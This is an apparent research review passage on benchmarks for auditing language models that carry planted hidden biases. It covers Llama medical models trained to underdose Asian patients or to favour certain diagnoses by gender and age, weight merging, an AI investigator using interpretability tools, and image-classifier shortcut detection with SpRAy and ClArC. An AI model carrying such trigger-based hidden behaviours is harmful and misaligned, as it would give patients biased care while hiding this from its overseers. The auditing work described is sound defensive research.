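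For a more realistic test, they planted three biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The first favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, the second favours aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients.

The biased answer was medically correct in half of the training cases with the trigger. The model could have learned medicine instead of the bias if that answer had always been correct, and it would have lost too much of its medical knowledge if the answer had always been wrong.

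To pass the check for the dosage bias, a model had to choose the low-intensity option in at least 60% of cases with an Asian patient and at most 30% of cases with a patient of another race. The original Llama chose it in about 25% of cases in both groups. Of 603 candidate models, 163 passed the checks for their bias. Each rate came from only 50 test questions, so a true rate of 60% could easily appear as 53% or 67%, and some of the models probably passed by luck.

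### Moving back towards the original model

Among the models that passed, those trained with DPO kept more medical knowledge than those trained to imitate the biased answers. Wang, Bau and Wallace could improve them slightly by averaging the organism's internal numbers, or weights, with those of the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

If planting the bias changed a weight from 2 to 3, for example, setting q to 0.8 gives 2.8. One model with the age bias showed it about as often at q = 0.8 as before merging. As q fell, its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 or lower, it no longer showed the bias often enough to pass.

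Merging raised the average score over all measures of capability and naturalness from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. These gains are small, and the scoring favours merging because it treats the original model as the ideal. Ordinary training also changes a model's style and abilities, so a model that differs from the original can still be realistic. Merging can also weaken the bias too much. Only 58 of 315 merged candidates passed the behaviour check, compared with 34 of the 72 DPO candidates before merging.

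### Conflicting advice on chat data

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing chat data into training without a specific reason, and present this as a disagreement with Minder and colleagues. In all six comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, lowering the score by 0.028 to 0.157. The models had picked up the formatting of the added conversations. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning texts contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama.

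The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because both the models and the added data differed. Minder and colleagues diluted false documents with plain web text to remove a strong trace in the activations. The clinical models were trained to give only an answer choice, and they had almost no such trace even without mixing. The data added to their training consisted of an assistant's answers in a recognisable style. A tester can check for a trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one, choosing data that doesn't impose a new style.

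Mixing in chat data also had benefits that the general advice leaves out. In the gender bias case, models trained by imitation kept 96% of the original model's medical accuracy with chat data and 79% without it.

### Are healthier models easier to diagnose?

The language model Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, investigated all 163 clinical models. For each one, it started with ten of the clinical model's answers and could then invent medical cases to test its hypotheses. In some conditions, it could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. A judge compared its conclusion with the planted bias and graded the conclusion from 1 to 5.

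The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, which matches how often the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning. They mentioned race in 79% of the cases where they chose the biased answer, gender in 44%, and age in 9%.

All three tools improved the investigator's average grade on race. For one model, the Jacobian lens returned words such as "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal", and the investigator correctly identified underdosing as the problem. On age, where the investigator most needed help, steering lowered its average grade by 0.21. For another model, a steered answer included a made-up prescription for lithium, and in one run the investigator spent all its remaining effort on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium.

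The researchers then asked whether tools reveal more about organisms that stay close to the original model, and found mixed evidence. On 19 organisms from the *Model Organism Lottery* collection, success with the logit lens rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). On the clinical models, the relationship depended on the bias. For race, the Jacobian lens produced more relevant words for models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but for gender it produced fewer for models with better chat quality (−0.40).

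These clinical results use two different measures of capability, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a more capable model isn't always easier to diagnose. Wang, Bau and Wallace say that they found correlations and did not show that capability causes a tool to work. The type of training could affect both, for example by preserving a model's knowledge and separately making the planted behaviour easier to read.

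Wang, Bau and Wallace's result also appears to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that quirks from a normal DPO stage are harder to recover, but the two groups use "realistic" in different senses. Szablewski and colleagues changed how the behaviour entered the model, while Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how much of the original model remained afterwards. A model organism can be realistic in one sense but not the other, so a good benchmark has to report both.

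### Tools on faults that nobody planted

Another approach is to start with faults that arose by accident. Researchers call one kind the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to show that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the method behind this discovery, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy first makes a heat map for every image by passing the prediction score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. It then groups similar heat maps. A large group of maps that all highlight the same corner suggests that the model is using something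 in that corner, and a person can look at those images to find out what it is.

ClArC, short for Class Artifact Compensation, goes from finding an artifact to removing its influence. Anders and colleagues developed it in work that dates back to 2019. One version finds a direction v for the artifact in the model's activations, as TCAV does for a concept, then changes the activations x of every image:

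h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here v has length 1, and z is the average activation for images without the artifact. The formula sets the artifact's component to its average value in clean images and leaves the other components unchanged. Minder and colleagues later used the same kind of replacement to test for overfitting, but they used the original model's activations instead of the clean average.

If the correction removes the model's errors on images that have the artifact or the label but not both, that is good evidence that the model had relied on the artifact. But if the direction partly represents the horse as well as the copyright tag, removing it will make the model worse at recognising horses.

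ClArC needs images already sorted by whether they contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could do the sorting. They compared five ways to correct a model, including two versions of ClArC, on synthetic and real images. They ran each method that needs sorted images twice, once with the true groups and once with the groups SpRAy found.

SpRAy struggled when features were complex and when very few images went against the spurious pattern. Suppose 98 of 100 smiling faces have a bold watermark and two have a faint one. Those two images are the best evidence of whether the model recognises smiles or watermarks, but a method that looks for groups can easily overlook them. They are also too few to show reliably which correction works best. Corrections based on explanation methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation,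 which retrains the model on images edited to break the spurious pattern and doesn't need sorted images.

Delzer and Bender's test is not purely natural either, because they controlled the spurious pattern in every dataset, including the real photographs. In a set of celebrity portraits, they added a watermark to every image and usually made it bolder on smiling faces. They needed to know the true groups to judge whether SpRAy had found them.

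### Why natural faults lack a complete answer key

A reliance check can confirm a natural artifact after a tool or a person has suggested it. For instance, removing the ratings from film reviews shows whether a model uses them. A tester can therefore measure how many of a tool's suggestions are right, but not how many faults the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Suppose a tool suggests five artifacts in a medical model and reliance checks confirm four. Its precision is 80%, but its output doesn't reveal its recall, which is 100% if those four are the model's only faults and 10% if the model has 40.

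A benchmark made only from well-known natural artifacts would favour the kinds of tools that discovered them. Researchers know about the copyright tag because a heat map can show it clearly as a small object in a fixed place. Faults that spread over the whole image or depend on several features together are less likely to have become well known.

It can also be hard to tell whether a natural pattern is a fault. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia detector that relied on markers identifying the hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The markers predict the disease in that data but become misleading when the model is used at a new hospital. A planted rule avoids this ambiguity because the tester decides beforehand that it is wrong.

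Sindlinger and colleagues removed a natural feature from the data and retrained the model, which gives firmer evidence about that feature. But testing each feature this way requires another round of training, and researchers must already suspect the feature.
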